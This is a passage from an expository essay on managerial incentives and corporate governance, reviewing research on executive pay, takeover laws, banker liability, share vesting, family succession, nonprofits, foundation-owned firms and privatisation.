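The model fits those years better than others. From the 1940s to the mid-1970s, for example, executive pay hardly changed, although large companies grew a great deal. The capture theory doesn't easily explain this period either, unless managers had less power over boards then or public outrage restrained them more. International comparisons partly support both explanations. Edmans and his co-authors, who include Gabaix, cite research on 14 countries that found higher pay in companies with more independent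 boards and more institutional investors, where capture should be hardest. But companies with large inside shareholders, such as families, paid less, as Bebchuk and Fried would expect.

Shareholders could also pay heavily for incentives through simple error, without anyone setting out to exploit them. In 1990, Jensen and Murphy recommended more pay in shares and options, and expected companies to cut salaries and bonuses in return. Murphy recalls that companies instead added the options to pay that was already competitive. Directors often treated options as nearly free, because granting them required no cash and did not reduce reported profit. Executives valued the options at less than they cost shareholders, because they already had too much of their wealth in one company.

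How a chief executive does her job usually matters more to shareholders than how much she is paid. If 0.34% of a company's shares is worth $67 million, the whole company is worth about $20 billion, and the median pay of $10.1 million in 2014 was about 0.05% of that. But if managers influence the design of their pay, comparisons of stakes and results become even harder to interpret, because a large award could be a remedy for poor supervision or a result of it.

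### Bank chiefs before 2008

The banking crisis tested whether large stakes prevent disasters. In *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis* (2011), Rüdiger Fahlenbrach and René Stulz found that American banks whose chief executives' interests were more closely aligned with shareholders' did no better in the crisis, and there was some evidence that they did worse. The chief executives lost about $30 million each on average. Colonnello and his co-authors note that the study covered 98 large financial institutions and found no chief executive who had used derivatives to protect himself against a fall in his own bank's shares. Fahlenbrach and Stulz also found no sign that chief executives had sold shares because they saw the crisis coming. They concluded that bad incentives were unlikely to have been the main cause of the crisis.

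Bebchuk, Alma Cohen and Holger Spamann objected that such losses were only part of the executives' financial results. In *The Wages of Failure* (2010), they added up what the top five executives at each of two investment banks, Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers, received from bonuses and share sales between 2000 and 2008. The Bear Stearns team received about $1.4 billion and the Lehman team about $1 billion. These sums were larger than the value of the shares they held at the start, so the executives came out ahead even though their remaining shares lost nearly all their value.

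Both accounts can be true, because they concern different moments. In 2007 a bank chief could no longer lose the money he had cashed in years before. Only his remaining shares gave him a reason to be careful, though he still had a great many. In 2003 he could expect to turn several years of high profits into cash before any risky loans failed. If a risk would bring him $50 million in bonuses and share sales over four years, and then had a one in five chance of wiping out shares worth $100 million, he would gain $30 million on average by taking it. Shareholders who kept their shares throughout could lose on the same risk. Bear Stearns and Lehman show that this temptation existed, but they are only two banks, chosen because they collapsed, so they can't show how often it determined what bankers did.

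We should also expect Fahlenbrach and Stulz's result if the chiefs served their shareholders loyally by taking gambles whose worst losses would fall on lenders and taxpayers. The comparison can't distinguish this from honest misjudgement, because a chief would have kept his shares until the crash whether he thought the risk was worth taking or didn't see it.

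## Experiments: what happened when managers' stakes were changed

Companies choose their managers' stakes, so economists have looked for natural experiments. In these, something unrelated to a company's prospects, such as a new law or the date of a wedding, changes what some managers stand to gain or lose. In a few cases, researchers have changed people's pay themselves.

### Protection from takeovers

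Between 1985 and 1991, 30 American states passed business combination laws, which made hostile takeovers harder to finance. Many buyers in the 1980s borrowed most of the price and planned to repay the loan by selling parts of the company. Under the new laws, anyone who bought a large block of shares without the board's prior approval had to wait three to five years before merging with the company or selling its assets. Because managers have a lot of influence over boards, the laws nearly gave them a veto over hostile takeovers. The laws didn't change managers' shareholdings, but they gave managers less reason to fear for their jobs.

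Bertrand and Mullainathan studied what managers did with this freedom in *Enjoying the Quiet Life?* (2003), using more than 224,000 yearly records of American factories from 1976 to 1995. A company is subject to the takeover law of the state where it is incorporated, but it often has factories in other states. For example, two factories in New York might belong to companies incorporated in different states, the first in Delaware, which passed its takeover law in 1988, and the second in California, which never passed one. A recession in New York would hit both factories, but the Delaware law would affect only the first. If wages then rose by 3% in the first and 1.7% in the second, the researchers would attribute the difference of 1.3 percentage points to the law. Economists call this method difference-in-differences.

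Production workers' wages rose by about 1.3% in the protected companies, and wages in head offices and other administrative offices rose by about 4%. In an average year, companies closed or sold about 9% of their factories, and the laws reduced that figure by about 2 percentage points. The rate at which they built or bought factories, normally about 6.5% a year, also fell by about 2 points. The companies therefore stayed roughly the same size, with older factories. Their return on capital fell by 0.8 percentage points, from an average of 21%, and the typical factory fell by just over one percentile in its industry's productivity ranking.

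Jensen had expected managers who were free to do as they liked to build empires. These managers did hire more office staff, but otherwise they seemed to prefer avoiding trouble. Closing a factory can mean a fight with the union, and opening one can mean learning an unfamiliar business. Paying higher wages may have reduced conflict with the workers. Bertrand and Mullainathan took the phrase "quiet life" from the economist John Hicks, who had called it the best of all monopoly profits.

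The manager in the earlier headquarters example owned no shares and valued her job at $2 million, so a 5-percentage-point rise in her chance of dismissal meant an average loss of $100,000. If she would pay $50,000 to avoid the stress of closing an outdated factory, but keeping it open carries that same risk, she closes it. If a new law cuts the added risk to 1 point, her expected loss falls to $20,000, which is less than the $50,000, so she leaves the factory open.

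Employees gained from the managers' freedom, at least in the short run. But productivity fell, so the managers were not just moving money from shareholders to staff.

Giroud and Mueller (2009), in *Does Corporate Governance Matter in Competitive Industries?*, found that the laws significantly reduced operating performance only in industries with little competition. Wages, overheads and the cost of supplies also rose only in those industries. This fits the theory that rivals limit how much a company can waste, but the study relies on the same laws, so any doubts about them apply here too.

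### Did the laws protect anyone?

Arizona's law was known as the "Greyhound Bill" because executives of the bus company Greyhound had practically written it. In other states, too, a single company that feared a takeover often persuaded the state to pass its law. Bertrand and Mullainathan found this reassuring, since one company's fears are unlikely to coincide with a change in the fortunes of every company incorporated in the state. They also found no sign that wages, closures or productivity began to change in the year before a law passed. However, companies that were about to gain protection opened unusually many factories that year, which a law not yet in force shouldn't have caused. And the fall in return on capital almost disappeared when the researchers let large and small factories follow different trends.

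In *Institutional and Legal Context in Natural Experiments* (2018), Karpoff and Wittry argued that researchers had paid too little attention to the legal setting. A company might already have had strong takeover defences of its own, or another state law might have protected it. Court rulings changed how effective each law was, and the companies that lobbied for a law were not a random selection. When Karpoff and Wittry accounted for these factors, the conclusions of nine earlier studies changed substantially. In a simple analysis, business combination laws appeared to affect all seven outcomes they examined, including profitability and investment. After the adjustments, only the effects on debt, overheads and asset growth remained statistically significant. But they rejected the idea that every such result must be an accident.

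Several legal scholars have a more basic objection, based on a defence called the poison pill. When a hostile buyer acquires too many shares, the board gives all the other shareholders the right to new shares. If the buyer owns 20 of a company's 100 shares and each of the other 80 brings its owner one new share, the buyer's stake falls from 20% to 11%. A board can adopt a pill in a day, so a company without one still has most of the protection, which lawyers call a "shadow pill". Delaware's courts approved the pill in 1985, three years before the state passed its business combination law. About 45% of the companies in Bertrand and Mullainathan's data were incorporated in Delaware, and on this view the law gave their managers almost no new protection.

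The results held up when Bertrand and Mullainathan left out Delaware companies, although courts in other states tended to follow Delaware's lead. The evidence on whether the laws reduced takeovers is mixed. One study found that takeover attempts rose 48% less in states that passed antitakeover laws, while another found little evidence of any effect. Investors seem to have thought the laws mattered, since affected companies' share prices fell by about 0.5% on average, according to a summary of early research.

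In *State Antitakeover Provisions Don't Actually Do Much*, Baker (2025) tested whether the usual statistical method was at fault. States passed their laws in different years, and the method sometimes compares companies that have just gained protection with companies that were already protected. Suppose a law reduces a company's yearly profits by $1 million in the first year and $3 million in each later year. State A passes the law in 1987 and state B in 1988. In 1988, each company's profits fall by $1 million in B and by a further $2 million in A. Compared with companies in A, those in B seem to have done $1 million better, so the law appears to have raised profits.

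Baker reanalysed Karpoff and Wittry's seven outcomes with methods that avoid such comparisons, and checked whether the changes began when the laws did. He found little evidence that business combination laws affected any of the seven. Laws that endorsed poison pills might have led companies to borrow slightly more, but that result was uncertain and contradicts the theory that managers protected from takeovers avoid debt because debt restrains them. Baker kept this conclusion in a November 2025 version of the paper, *The Dubious Impact of State Antitakeover Provisions*.

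Baker's results weaken the case for the quiet life without disproving it. He used company accounts, so he didn't retest the findings about factory closures and productivity. His estimates are also imprecise. In one of his models, the effect of poison pill laws on return on assets could be anything from a fall of 3 percentage points to a rise of 1.7. That range includes no effect, but also a loss large enough to matter to shareholders. Researchers are still looking for a better test. *Shadow Pills, Visible Pill Policy, and Firm Value* (2026) studies the laws that endorsed poison pills, on the grounds that these laws strengthened both the pills companies had adopted and the ones they could adopt later.

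### Bankers and their wives' property

Takeover laws change a manager's risk of losing her job. Personal liability puts her own property at risk and can make her bear losses that would otherwise fall on people outside the company.

In nineteenth-century America, a husband's creditors could traditionally seize much of the property his wife had brought to the marriage. New England states then passed laws protecting the property of women who married afterwards. Two bankers could run similar banks and live in equally rich households, but the one who had married before his state's law had more to lose if his bank failed. *For Richer, for Poorer* (Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran, 2021) used this difference to study New England banks between 1867 and 1880.

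An example shows why the wedding date might matter. A banker has $20,000 of shares in his bank and no other property of his own. His wife has $30,000. If the bank fails, his shares become worthless and creditors can claim another $20,000 from him. He is considering a set of risky loans that is equally likely to earn him $25,000 or ruin the bank.

| | If the loans succeed | If the bank fails | On average |
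|---|---|---|---|
| Married before the law | +$25,000 | −$40,000 | −$7,500 |
| Married after the law | +$25,000 | −$20,000 | +$2,500 |

The first banker turns the loans down and the second makes them, although both own the same number of shares. Owning more shares wouldn't necessarily have made the second banker cautious, because it would also have increased his profit if the loans succeeded.

The banks' records fit this reasoning. Banks whose managers had married after such a law took effect borrowed more relative to their own capital, made more risky and fraudulent loans, and were slower to admit their losses. They also lost more capital and deposits in the depression of 1873 to 1878. Greater liability for managers seems to have protected shareholders and depositors.

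Couples didn't marry at random dates, however. Bankers who married after the law were probably younger on average than those who married before it, and younger bankers might take more risks or make more mistakes. Koudijs and his co-authors found the largest effects among bankers whose liability had fallen the most, which youth alone wouldn't explain. But bankers who married rich women might have differed from others in other ways.

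Making bankers more cautious could also do harm if it stopped them from financing useful but risky projects. To test this, Koudijs and colleagues checked which of about 1,000 manufacturers in the 1870 census had adopted steam power, an expensive new technology. Manufacturers in counties with more bank capital were more likely to use steam, but it made no difference whether the local bank presidents had married before or after the law. By this measure, the riskier banks didn't do more to help their counties adopt new technology. Steam is only one kind of investment, though, and manufacturers could have had other sources of money.

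Some American states also made bank shareholders liable. Under double liability, a shareholder of a failed bank could lose his investment and owe up to the same amount again. *Extended Liability at Early American Banks* finds that double liability was associated with more concentrated shareholdings, and that switching to it changed how much banks borrowed in New York and Pennsylvania. Larger shareholders may have watched managers more closely, but liability can also change who is willing to own or run a bank.

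The marriage laws are relevant to the bank chiefs of 2008, who could keep what they had already earned from bonuses and share sales. A banker whose household was liable would have had less opportunity to put his gains out of creditors' reach before the bank failed.

### When shares vest

Chief executives usually have to wait several years before they can sell the shares their boards award them. The wait ends on the vesting date, which can change a chief executive's interests even if the number of shares she owns stays the same.

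Suppose a manager owns 2 million shares. By postponing a research project, she could raise this quarter's share price by 50 cents, but the price would later settle 10 cents lower than if she had gone ahead. If she can sell 500,000 shares this quarter, she gains $250,000 on those and loses $150,000 on the other 1.5 million, so she postpones the project. If she can sell only 100,000, she gains $50,000 and loses $190,000, so she goes ahead.

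Edmans, Fang and Lewellen (2017), in *Equity Vesting and Investment*, looked at how many of chief executives' shares and options were scheduled to vest. Comparing chief executives who sold shares with those who didn't would have been misleading, because one who sees few good investments ahead might both sell her shares and cut spending. Boards had usually made the awards several years before they vested, when they could hardly have known what investments the company would have available.

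Edmans and colleagues found that companies held back investment when more of the chief executive's shares were vesting. A typical-sized increase in the amount vesting (one standard deviation) went with a reduction in the growth of research and capital spending equal to 0.2% of the company's assets a year, or $20 million at a company with $10 billion of assets. This reduction is about 11% of the average ratio of investment to assets. In quarters when more shares were vesting, companies also tended to issue more optimistic earnings forecasts, and outside analysts raised theirs.

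Lower investment isn't always bad for shareholders. Jensen's oil companies would have served their shareholders better by spending less, and a chief executive who is about to sell her shares may cancel projects she should never have begun. But the best level of investment shouldn't depend on when she can sell. If she cut investment when her shares vested, she was either cutting good projects then or tolerating bad ones the rest of the time. Her decisions followed her own interests in both cases, although the study doesn't establish which mistake was more common.

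A board might also have set the vesting date for the end of a large project, when spending would have dropped anyway. That would weaken the study's conclusion. But vesting dates are much harder to adjust to current events than share sales are, and the findings match what finance chiefs told researchers about cutting research to meet earnings targets.

Longer vesting periods postpone this temptation without removing it. A board can weaken it by letting a few shares vest at a time, so that no quarter is unusually profitable for the chief executive. In the example, she could still sell 500,000 shares in total, but in five batches of 100,000, so she would never gain enough in a single quarter to make postponing the project worthwhile.

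### Sons, daughters and family companies

Managers with a stake in the results can still manage badly. Family heirs often own shares or expect to inherit them, and many care about the company's name, but their families may have chosen them over abler outsiders.

Comparing heirs with outsiders wouldn't be fair, because a family might hire an outsider only when the company is in trouble. To get around this, Bennedsen, Nielsen and colleagues (2006), in *Inside the Family Firm*, used the sex of the departing chief executive's first child, which is close to random. The study covered about 5,000 successions in Denmark, where researchers have access to unusually detailed personal data. According to a Global Network for Advanced Management article (2017), the chance that the company passed to a family member rose from 30% to 40% if the first child was a son.

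Most families would have made the same choice whether their first child was a boy or a girl. The child's sex changed the choice in about one company in ten, so those companies must account for any difference between the two groups. If profitability fell by 0.4 percentage points more in companies with a first-born son, for example, the implied effect of choosing a relative would be a fall of 0.4 ÷ 0.1, or 4 percentage points.

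Bennedsen and colleagues estimated that family succession reduced a company's annual operating profit by at least 4% of its assets. A company with $10 million of assets would earn at least $400,000 less a year. A simple comparison of companies run by heirs with those run by outsiders suggested a much smaller drop, perhaps because families tend to keep control when a company's prospects are good.

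The heirs did especially badly in fast-growing industries, relatively large companies, and companies with highly skilled workforces. This suggests that many lacked the ability for demanding jobs. Laziness may also have played a part, since parents are probably slower to dismiss a son than a hired manager. Either way, an owner's interest in the company wasn't enough to make them good at running it. The study doesn't show how heirs would have performed with smaller stakes, so it provides little evidence about whether people work harder when they have more to gain.

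The result also assumes that the child's sex affects the company only through the choice of a successor. *Planning for Family Succession* casts some doubt on this, finding that chief executives' sons and daughters differ in income, board membership and shareholdings well before the succession. A son who has spent ten years on the board may already have helped or harmed the company before taking over. A comparison of profits just before and after the handover could then miss some of his influence or attribute to the handover a change that began earlier.

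That study also finds that departing chiefs' children don't appear to perform worse than professional managers, although other relatives do. This conflicts with the Danish estimate, at least if that estimate applies to children. The results may differ because the studies measure different groups. The Danish method focuses on families who would have chosen someone else if their first child had been a girl, and an heir chosen for his sex may be worse than one the family spent years preparing. Both studies are a reason for families to consider professional managers, but neither shows that heirs always do worse.

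### A bonus on a fruit farm

Researchers can avoid many of these difficulties by changing managers' pay themselves. In *Incentives for Managers and Inequality Among Workers*, Bandiera, Barankay and Rasul (2006) did so on a fruit farm where managers had been earning fixed wages. The farm began to pay them a bonus based on the average productivity of the workers they managed.

Average productivity rose by 21%, according to the Innovation Growth Lab, which collects results from experiments on business policy. Managers gave more of their attention to the most able workers. They also employed the least able less often and dismissed them more readily. As a result, workers' earnings became more unequal.

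These two responses can have different effects on the owner's profit. If nine pickers each pick 10 kilograms an hour and a tenth picks 5, the average is 9.5. If the manager sends the slow picker home, the average rises to 10, but the farm's output falls from 95 kilograms an hour to 90. If he replaces the slow picker with someone who picks 10, the average is still 10, but output rises to 100. A bonus based on the average pays the manager the same in both cases, so the owner also has to make sure the manager doesn't leave fruit in the fields.

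The 21% rise is therefore not a 21% rise in profit, and it is measured before deducting the cost of the bonuses. But it is good evidence that managers on fixed wages had been leaving improvements undone. The researchers knew exactly what the farm had changed and when, whereas a new law might have coincided with a takeover boom or a change in the courts.

They still had to separate the effect of the bonus from the effect of the fruit ripening. A typical change in a field's stage of life reduced productivity by 22%, almost as much as the bonus raised it. With only one farm, an error in adjusting for field conditions could make the bonus look more or less effective than it was. Fruit picking is also unusually easy to measure, so a similar bonus might have much less effect on someone running a research laboratory.

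The bonus made the farm more efficient, which helped the owner but hurt some workers. Before the bonus, managers may have kept giving shifts to the slowest pickers, whether out of kindness, indifference or a dislike of dismissing people.

### Taking risks for strangers

A laboratory experiment can offer several kinds of pay for the same decision, which a company can seldom do. In *Risking Other People's Money* (2013), Andersson, Holm and colleagues asked a large random sample of people to take risks that affected others. Some had no special incentive to gamble. Others had hedged contracts, which shielded them from the downside of a gamble, or tournament pay, which rewarded them for outperforming rivals.

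Such contracts can encourage risk. For example, a client might have a safe investment that will return $100 and a gamble with an even chance of returning $180 or nothing. The gamble returns $90 on average, so the client should prefer the safe investment unless he enjoys risk. But if the decision maker gets 10% of any return above $100, she earns nothing from the safe investment and an average of $4 from the gamble, so she has a reason to gamble against the client's interest.

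A tournament can have the same effect even if it doesn't reward absolute profit. Suppose three people invest for different clients, and the one with the highest return wins a prize. If all three choose the safe investment, they tie, and each has a one-third chance of the prize. If one of them gambles while the others play safe, her chance rises to one half. She may lose her client's money, but losing all of it is no worse for her in the contest than finishing just behind the others.

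Both kinds of incentive had a strong effect in the experiment. Decision makers who had them exposed other people to more risk than those who did not, though altruistic people responded less. In the version published in 2020, Andersson and colleagues put more emphasis on selfishness, concluding that people respond to these incentives without much apparent concern for those affected. The two descriptions are compatible, since altruism can reduce the response without coming close to preventing it.

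The broad sample makes it harder to dismiss the results as peculiar to bankers or students. But the participants were making simple decisions for other people in an experiment. The results could overstate risk-taking in a real bank, where a professional investor might meet her clients, worry about her licence, or hope to manage their money for another twenty years. They could also understate it, because she might work among colleagues who regard heavy risk-taking as normal. The experiment is mainly useful for showing that changing the contract is enough to increase harmful risk-taking, even among ordinary people.

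### Where the results conflict

Protection from takeovers may have made factory managers less active, while protection from personal liability made bankers take more risks. The difference can be explained by how much each still stood to gain from success once they had less to lose from failure. A manager with few shares gains little from an ambitious project, so when she no longer fears dismissal she has little reason to begin one. A banker with a share of the profits still has plenty to gain from taking risks, and protecting his household from liability gives him less reason to avoid them.

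"Giving managers a bigger stake" can mean several policies. A bonus that rises with success but never falls below zero may encourage effort, gambling or both. Shares also expose a manager to losses, but only until she can sell them, and she can lose no more than they are worth. Personal liability exposes her to losses greater than the value of her shares. Of the arrangements in these studies, personal liability most directly makes a decision maker answer for harm to people other than shareholders.

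The fruit farm study provides the clearest evidence that the same managers can do better when their pay depends on results, but it covered one farm with an easily measured product. The vesting study covers companies much more like those in the debate about executive pay, and the incentive seems to have made managers' view of the company's future less consistent. Takeover laws affected thousands of factories at large companies, but recent work leaves doubt about whether the laws gave managers much protection. Karpoff and Wittry conclude that some effects are real, while Baker finds almost none. They can't both be right about the same outcomes, and the newer methods support Baker's finding.

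The evidence on risk from the bankers is stronger than the evidence on laziness from the takeover laws, because the effect was largest where liability had changed most and the losses appeared in a real depression. The laboratory results agree, but the conditions were much more artificial. Neither study implies that unlimited liability would be best. A manager who could lose her house might refuse projects that were good for both the owners and the public, and the one test using steam power is too narrow to rule that out.

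## Organisations run by people with no financial stake

Universities, charities, hospitals and some very large companies have lasted for generations under boards whose members gain nothing financially when the organisation does well. Many have neither failed nor fallen behind, which suggests that good management does not require a financial stake. In some trades, they have served customers better than organisations whose owners had strong financial incentives.

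### Separating proposals from approval

Fama and Jensen (1983), in *Separation of Ownership and Control*, asked how an organisation can survive when the people who make its important decisions gain or lose little from them. They divided each decision into four steps: proposing it, approving it, carrying it out, and checking how it went and rewarding or punishing those responsible. The same people usually propose decisions and carry them out, and Fama and Jensen call these two steps decision management. They call approving and checking decision control. They argued that where managers have little stake, the organisations that survive give decision control to people other than those who propose and carry out the decisions.

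Suppose Daniel wants to open an unprofitable second branch because he would enjoy running two shops. If he can approve his own plans, Ruth ends up with the branch. If he needs the consent of Priya, an accountant on a fixed fee, he has to persuade someone who would get no enjoyment from it. She can refuse a bad plan even though she has no share of the profit. If Daniel proposes a bad branch every second year and Priya approves one bad plan in five, Ruth gets a bad branch one year in ten on average. But if Daniel chose Priya and supplies all her figures, she may approve nearly everything.

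Having different people propose and judge plans takes time, and in a small business the only person who knows enough to judge a plan may be the one proposing it. Fama and Jensen expected such businesses to let one person do both jobs and to make that person the owner. In a large organisation many people have the relevant knowledge, so the jobs are easier to divide.

Nonprofits need this separation more than companies do, because nobody can buy a nonprofit and replace its managers. Fama and Jensen used this to explain why nonprofit boards include few employees and consist largely of unpaid donors. A donor who has given a museum $1 million has no claim on its income, but she has shown that she cares how it spends the money. The Roman Catholic Church was the only donor-financed organisation they knew of without such a board. They suggested that its priests' vows, and training that is of little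 use elsewhere, tie the priests' interests to the Church's and so partly replace the board.

However, badly run organisations can also survive. A badly run charity with a large endowment can take decades to spend it, and tax exemptions can keep an inefficient hospital open. The law also requires many organisations to have a board, so the fact that surviving organisations have boards doesn't prove that boards are why they survived.

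### Customers who cannot judge quality

Henry Hansmann's *The Role of Nonprofit Enterprise* (1980) gave a reason why customers might prefer an organisation whose managers have no stake. A nonprofit can charge for its services, pay salaries and make a surplus, but it may not distribute that surplus to the people who control it. Hansmann argued that this ban reassures customers who cannot tell whether they got what they paid for.

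Suppose a nursing home has 100 residents, and each family pays $500 a month towards night nurses. The families are asleep at home, and the residents may be too confused to report whether a nurse came. An owner who dismisses the nurses can keep $600,000 a year. The salaried director of a nonprofit home cannot take that money. She might spend it on a grander office and a larger staff, but if those are worth only $60,000 to her, a modest amount of conscience or professional pride will stop her from dismissing the nurses.

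The same director has little reason to look for honest savings. If the home could save $600,000 by buying food and heating more cheaply, she would keep none of the money, whereas an owner would keep all of it. On Hansmann's theory, customers accept some waste in exchange for protection from cheating, and they should choose nonprofits mainly where quality is hard to judge.

*Rethinking the contract‐failure theory* (2026) disputes this and finds that nonprofits are not generally more trustworthy. It argues that comparing the two managers' personal gains from cheating is the wrong method. One reason to doubt the comparison is that the nonprofit director gains less by dismissing the nurses but may also lose less if families find out and move their parents elsewhere, because the lost income was never hers.

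### Quality that no contract specifies

Governments face a similar choice in deciding whether to run a prison themselves or pay a company to do it. *The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) models a manager who can work on two kinds of improvement. One cuts costs but also lowers quality in ways the contract doesn't forbid. The other raises quality. A contractor who controls the prison can cut costs without asking anyone and keep the savings. To be paid for better quality, he has to negotiate with the government, and the model assumes they split the gain equally. A public employee needs permission for either change. The government can also replace him and still use part of his idea, so he can bargain only over the part that would be lost without him.

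Suppose hiring cheaper guards would save $100,000 but cause $70,000 worth of extra violence, and a new training programme would bring $100,000 in net benefits. Each idea takes $40,000 worth of the manager's effort to work out. If the government could get 40% of the value of a public manager's idea without him, he gets half of the remaining 60%.

| | Cheaper guards | Training programme |
|---|---|---|
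| Gain to society, after effort | −$10,000 | +$60,000 |
| Contractor receives, before effort | $100,000 | $50,000 |
| Public manager receives, before effort | $9,000 | $30,000 |

The contractor makes both changes, because each brings him more than $40,000, and the public manager makes neither. Society is $50,000 better off with the contractor. But if no training programme were available, society would be $10,000 better off with the public manager, whose weak incentives stop him from doing harm. Hart and colleagues conclude that the case for public provision is strongest where cost-cutting badly damages quality and there is little room for improvement. Holmstrom and Milgrom's work on measured and unmeasured tasks supports a similar conclusion, but here the harm comes from the owner's power to act without permission rather than from a badly chosen bonus.

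American private prisons were about 10% cheaper per prisoner at the time. Wages accounted for nearly all of the difference, since public guards earned about 15% more and labour made up two-thirds of costs. Contracts covered meals and health care in detail but were vague about force and staffing. One Tennessee contract required only a quarter of the security staff to have a year's experience when the prison opened. A state review of three Tennessee prisons over 15 months counted 214 injuries at the private one, against 21 and 51 at the two public ones. Guards at the private prison reported using force 30 times, against 4 and 6. The reviewers still rated all three prisons highly and thought the private one might report more of its incidents. A survey of three women's prisons in New Mexico found better quality in the private one, so the evidence on prisons is suggestive at most.

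Private equity firms' purchases of American nursing homes provide a much larger test. These firms usually buy companies with a lot of borrowed money and aim to sell them at a profit within a few years, so they have unusually strong reasons to raise profits quickly. *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare* (2024), by Atul Gupta, Sabrina Howell and colleagues, studied the purchases using the records of patients covered by Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people.

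Comparing death rates directly would have misled the researchers, because the homes took in healthier patients after private equity firms bought them. Instead, they used people's tendency to choose a home nearby. A patient who lives closer to a home owned by private equity is more likely to go there than a similar patient who lives farther away, but living closer should not in itself affect her health. They estimated that going to such a home raised short-term mortality by 11%. If 170 of every 1,000 patients would otherwise have died, that means about 19 more deaths. An earlier version of the paper put the increase at 10% and the total at about 20,000 additional deaths over twelve years. The homes also employed fewer nurses and complied less well with care standards, which helps to explain the deaths.

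The estimate is valid only if patients' location affects them solely through their choice of nursing home, and it applies only to patients whose choice depends on distance. Most American nursing homes already had profit-seeking owners, so the study mainly compares owners with stronger and weaker incentives, rather than owners with people who have no financial stake. It is still the clearest evidence here that a manager's greater loyalty to owners can hurt everyone else. Families could not easily tell that nurses were missing, and the government paid much of the bill.

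### Companies owned by foundations

Buyers can judge beer, shipping and hearing aids reasonably well, however, so Hansmann's theory gives no reason for a nonprofit to sell them, and conventional agency theory predicts that it would do it badly. In Denmark, nonprofit bodies called industrial foundations have controlled such businesses for decades. The Carlsberg Foundation has controlled the Carlsberg brewery since 1882. *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms* (Hansmann and Thomsen, 2018) reports that these foundations control a quarter of Denmark's 100 largest companies, which account for much of the value of its stock market. Novo Nordisk and the shipping company Maersk are among them.

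A founder typically sets up the foundation near the end of his life and gives it his shares irrevocably. Its directors usually choose their own successors. They receive a fixed fee, averaging about $13,000 a year in one sample, and a tenth of them receive nothing. Shareholders cannot vote them out, and no bidder can buy the foundation's shares without their consent. Private parties generally cannot sue them for mismanagement. A public regulator can remove them for gross violations of the law, but not for low profits. Their average age is 64, so the prospect of future jobs gives them little incentive to perform well. In the earlier formula, their share a is zero and most of the usual sources of K are missing.

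Companies owned by foundations have been about as profitable as others. *Foundation Ownership and Economic Performance* (Thomsen, 1996) found that they did slightly better among the 300 largest Danish companies between 1982 and 1992. Later Danish comparisons of return on assets, return on equity and Tobin's Q found roughly equal performance, as did research in Germany and Sweden. According to Sasin's *Foundation Ownership and Firm Performance*, a business school's report of a talk by Thomsen, a study of 318 listed companies from 2000 to 2020 found that those controlled by foundations were more profitable.

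Hansmann and Thomsen give several reasons for caution. Foreign buyers often take over highly profitable Danish companies, which then leave the stock exchange and the comparison, while foundations can refuse to sell. The investor-owned companies that remain therefore look worse than the full group did. A foundation also has trouble raising new capital, so its company may take only its best opportunities. If capital costs 8% and the company invests $100 million at 15% but turns down another $100 million at 12%, its average return is higher but its owners forgo $4 million a year. Other research has found that foundation-owned companies grow more slowly, which fits this explanation. Small foundation-owned companies have also tended to earn less than their rivals, while large ones have tended to earn more.

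An advantage left over from the founder's time is unlikely to explain these companies' good results. Founders presumably hand over successful companies, but half the companies in Hansmann and Thomsen's sample had belonged to a foundation for more than fifty years, a long time for an early advantage to survive bad management. Monopoly is also unlikely to explain the results, because these companies sell more abroad than other Danish companies and so face more competition.

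The foundations' directors have no financial stake, but executives of the companies the foundations control can receive ordinary bonuses and shares. The Danish record therefore shows that people without a stake can supervise a business well, but it provides much less evidence that they could manage its daily operations.

### State-owned companies before and after sale

The people who control state-owned companies also have no personal claim on the profits, and the record of these companies supports Smith. William Megginson and Jeffry Netter reviewed the research on privatisation in *From State to Market* (2001) and concluded that companies generally became more efficient and more profitable after governments sold them. In one study they covered, of 61 companies in 18 countries, the average profit margin rose from about 5.5% of sales in the years before privatisation to about 8% afterwards,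 and sales per employee rose by about a tenth.

Profits can rise at the expense of employees or customers as well as through better management. Another study they reviewed, by Rafael La Porta and Florencio López-de-Silanes, tried to separate these sources for 218 Mexican companies. Privatisation roughly halved the workforce. About a third of the gain in profits came from saving the wages of workers who had lost their jobs, and a smaller part from higher prices, but more than half came from higher productivity. So the owners gained more than the study counted everyone else as losing.

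Governments choose which companies to sell and when, and they may sell the most promising ones first. They also often open the market to competitors at the same time, which could improve a company under any owner. Privatisation can also leave managers with little financial stake. When a government sells a telephone company to a million small investors, a salaried manager who owned none of it may end up owning a fraction of a percent. The threat of takeover or bankruptcy may matter more to her than her shares do.

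State ownership also changes a manager's instructions. Hart and colleagues point out that politicians can use state-owned companies to provide jobs and high wages for workers who will vote for them. A manager who has to earn a profit, protect jobs in a marginal constituency and keep fares low can excuse failure at any one of these by pointing to the others. Some of the poor performance that seems to result from managers having no financial stake may therefore result from their conflicting goals.

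### What the successful ones have in common

To find out which arrangements work, Hansmann and Thomsen compared foundations with one another rather than with ordinary owners. They scored 110 foundations on six yes-or-no questions. A foundation got a point each for sharing no more than two directors with its company, having a separate address, owning more than one company, and having a general charitable purpose. It could get another if the company had outside shareholders, whether private or through a stock exchange listing. Companies whose foundations scored higher were more profitable. An earlier version of the paper, *Managerial Distance and Virtual Ownership*, called what these features provide "managerial distance".

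This supports Fama and Jensen. At one extreme, the same people sit on the foundation's board and the company's board, and they can hardly supervise themselves. At the other, the foundation's directors see the company from outside and can compare it with a share price or a sister company. Profit might also create distance, since a profitable company can more easily pay for separate offices and buy a second business, although Hansmann and Thomsen argue that founders' choices, not recent profits, account for most of the differences. They suggest that distance may keep managers from winning the board over, or may encourage directors to think of themselves as the founder's heirs, but their data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

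The second explanation would help account for a Danish failure. After the law changed in 1988, 17 savings associations became companies, many of them controlled by new foundations. Only six survived to 2009. Some failed in the financial crisis after taking excessive risks, which critics blamed partly on weak supervision by the foundations' directors. These directors had no admired founder to live up to. But they were supervising banks, and banks failed in many countries under every kind of owner, so the missing founder may have had little to do with it. The failures do show that directors who have nothing to gain from excessive risks don't always prevent them.

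A clear purpose also seems to help. The charter of the Hempel Foundation, which owns a paint company, puts continuing the business on a sound economic basis ahead of charity. Its directors therefore know which to favour when the two conflict, whereas the head of a state railway may not know which goal comes first. Reputation probably helps too, since Thomsen has reported that foundation-owned companies are better regarded than others, and their directors would presumably be ashamed to lose that standing. Competition also helps. If Carlsberg's beer gets worse, drinkers can easily buy another brand, while prisoners cannot move to another prison and nursing home residents seldom change homes.

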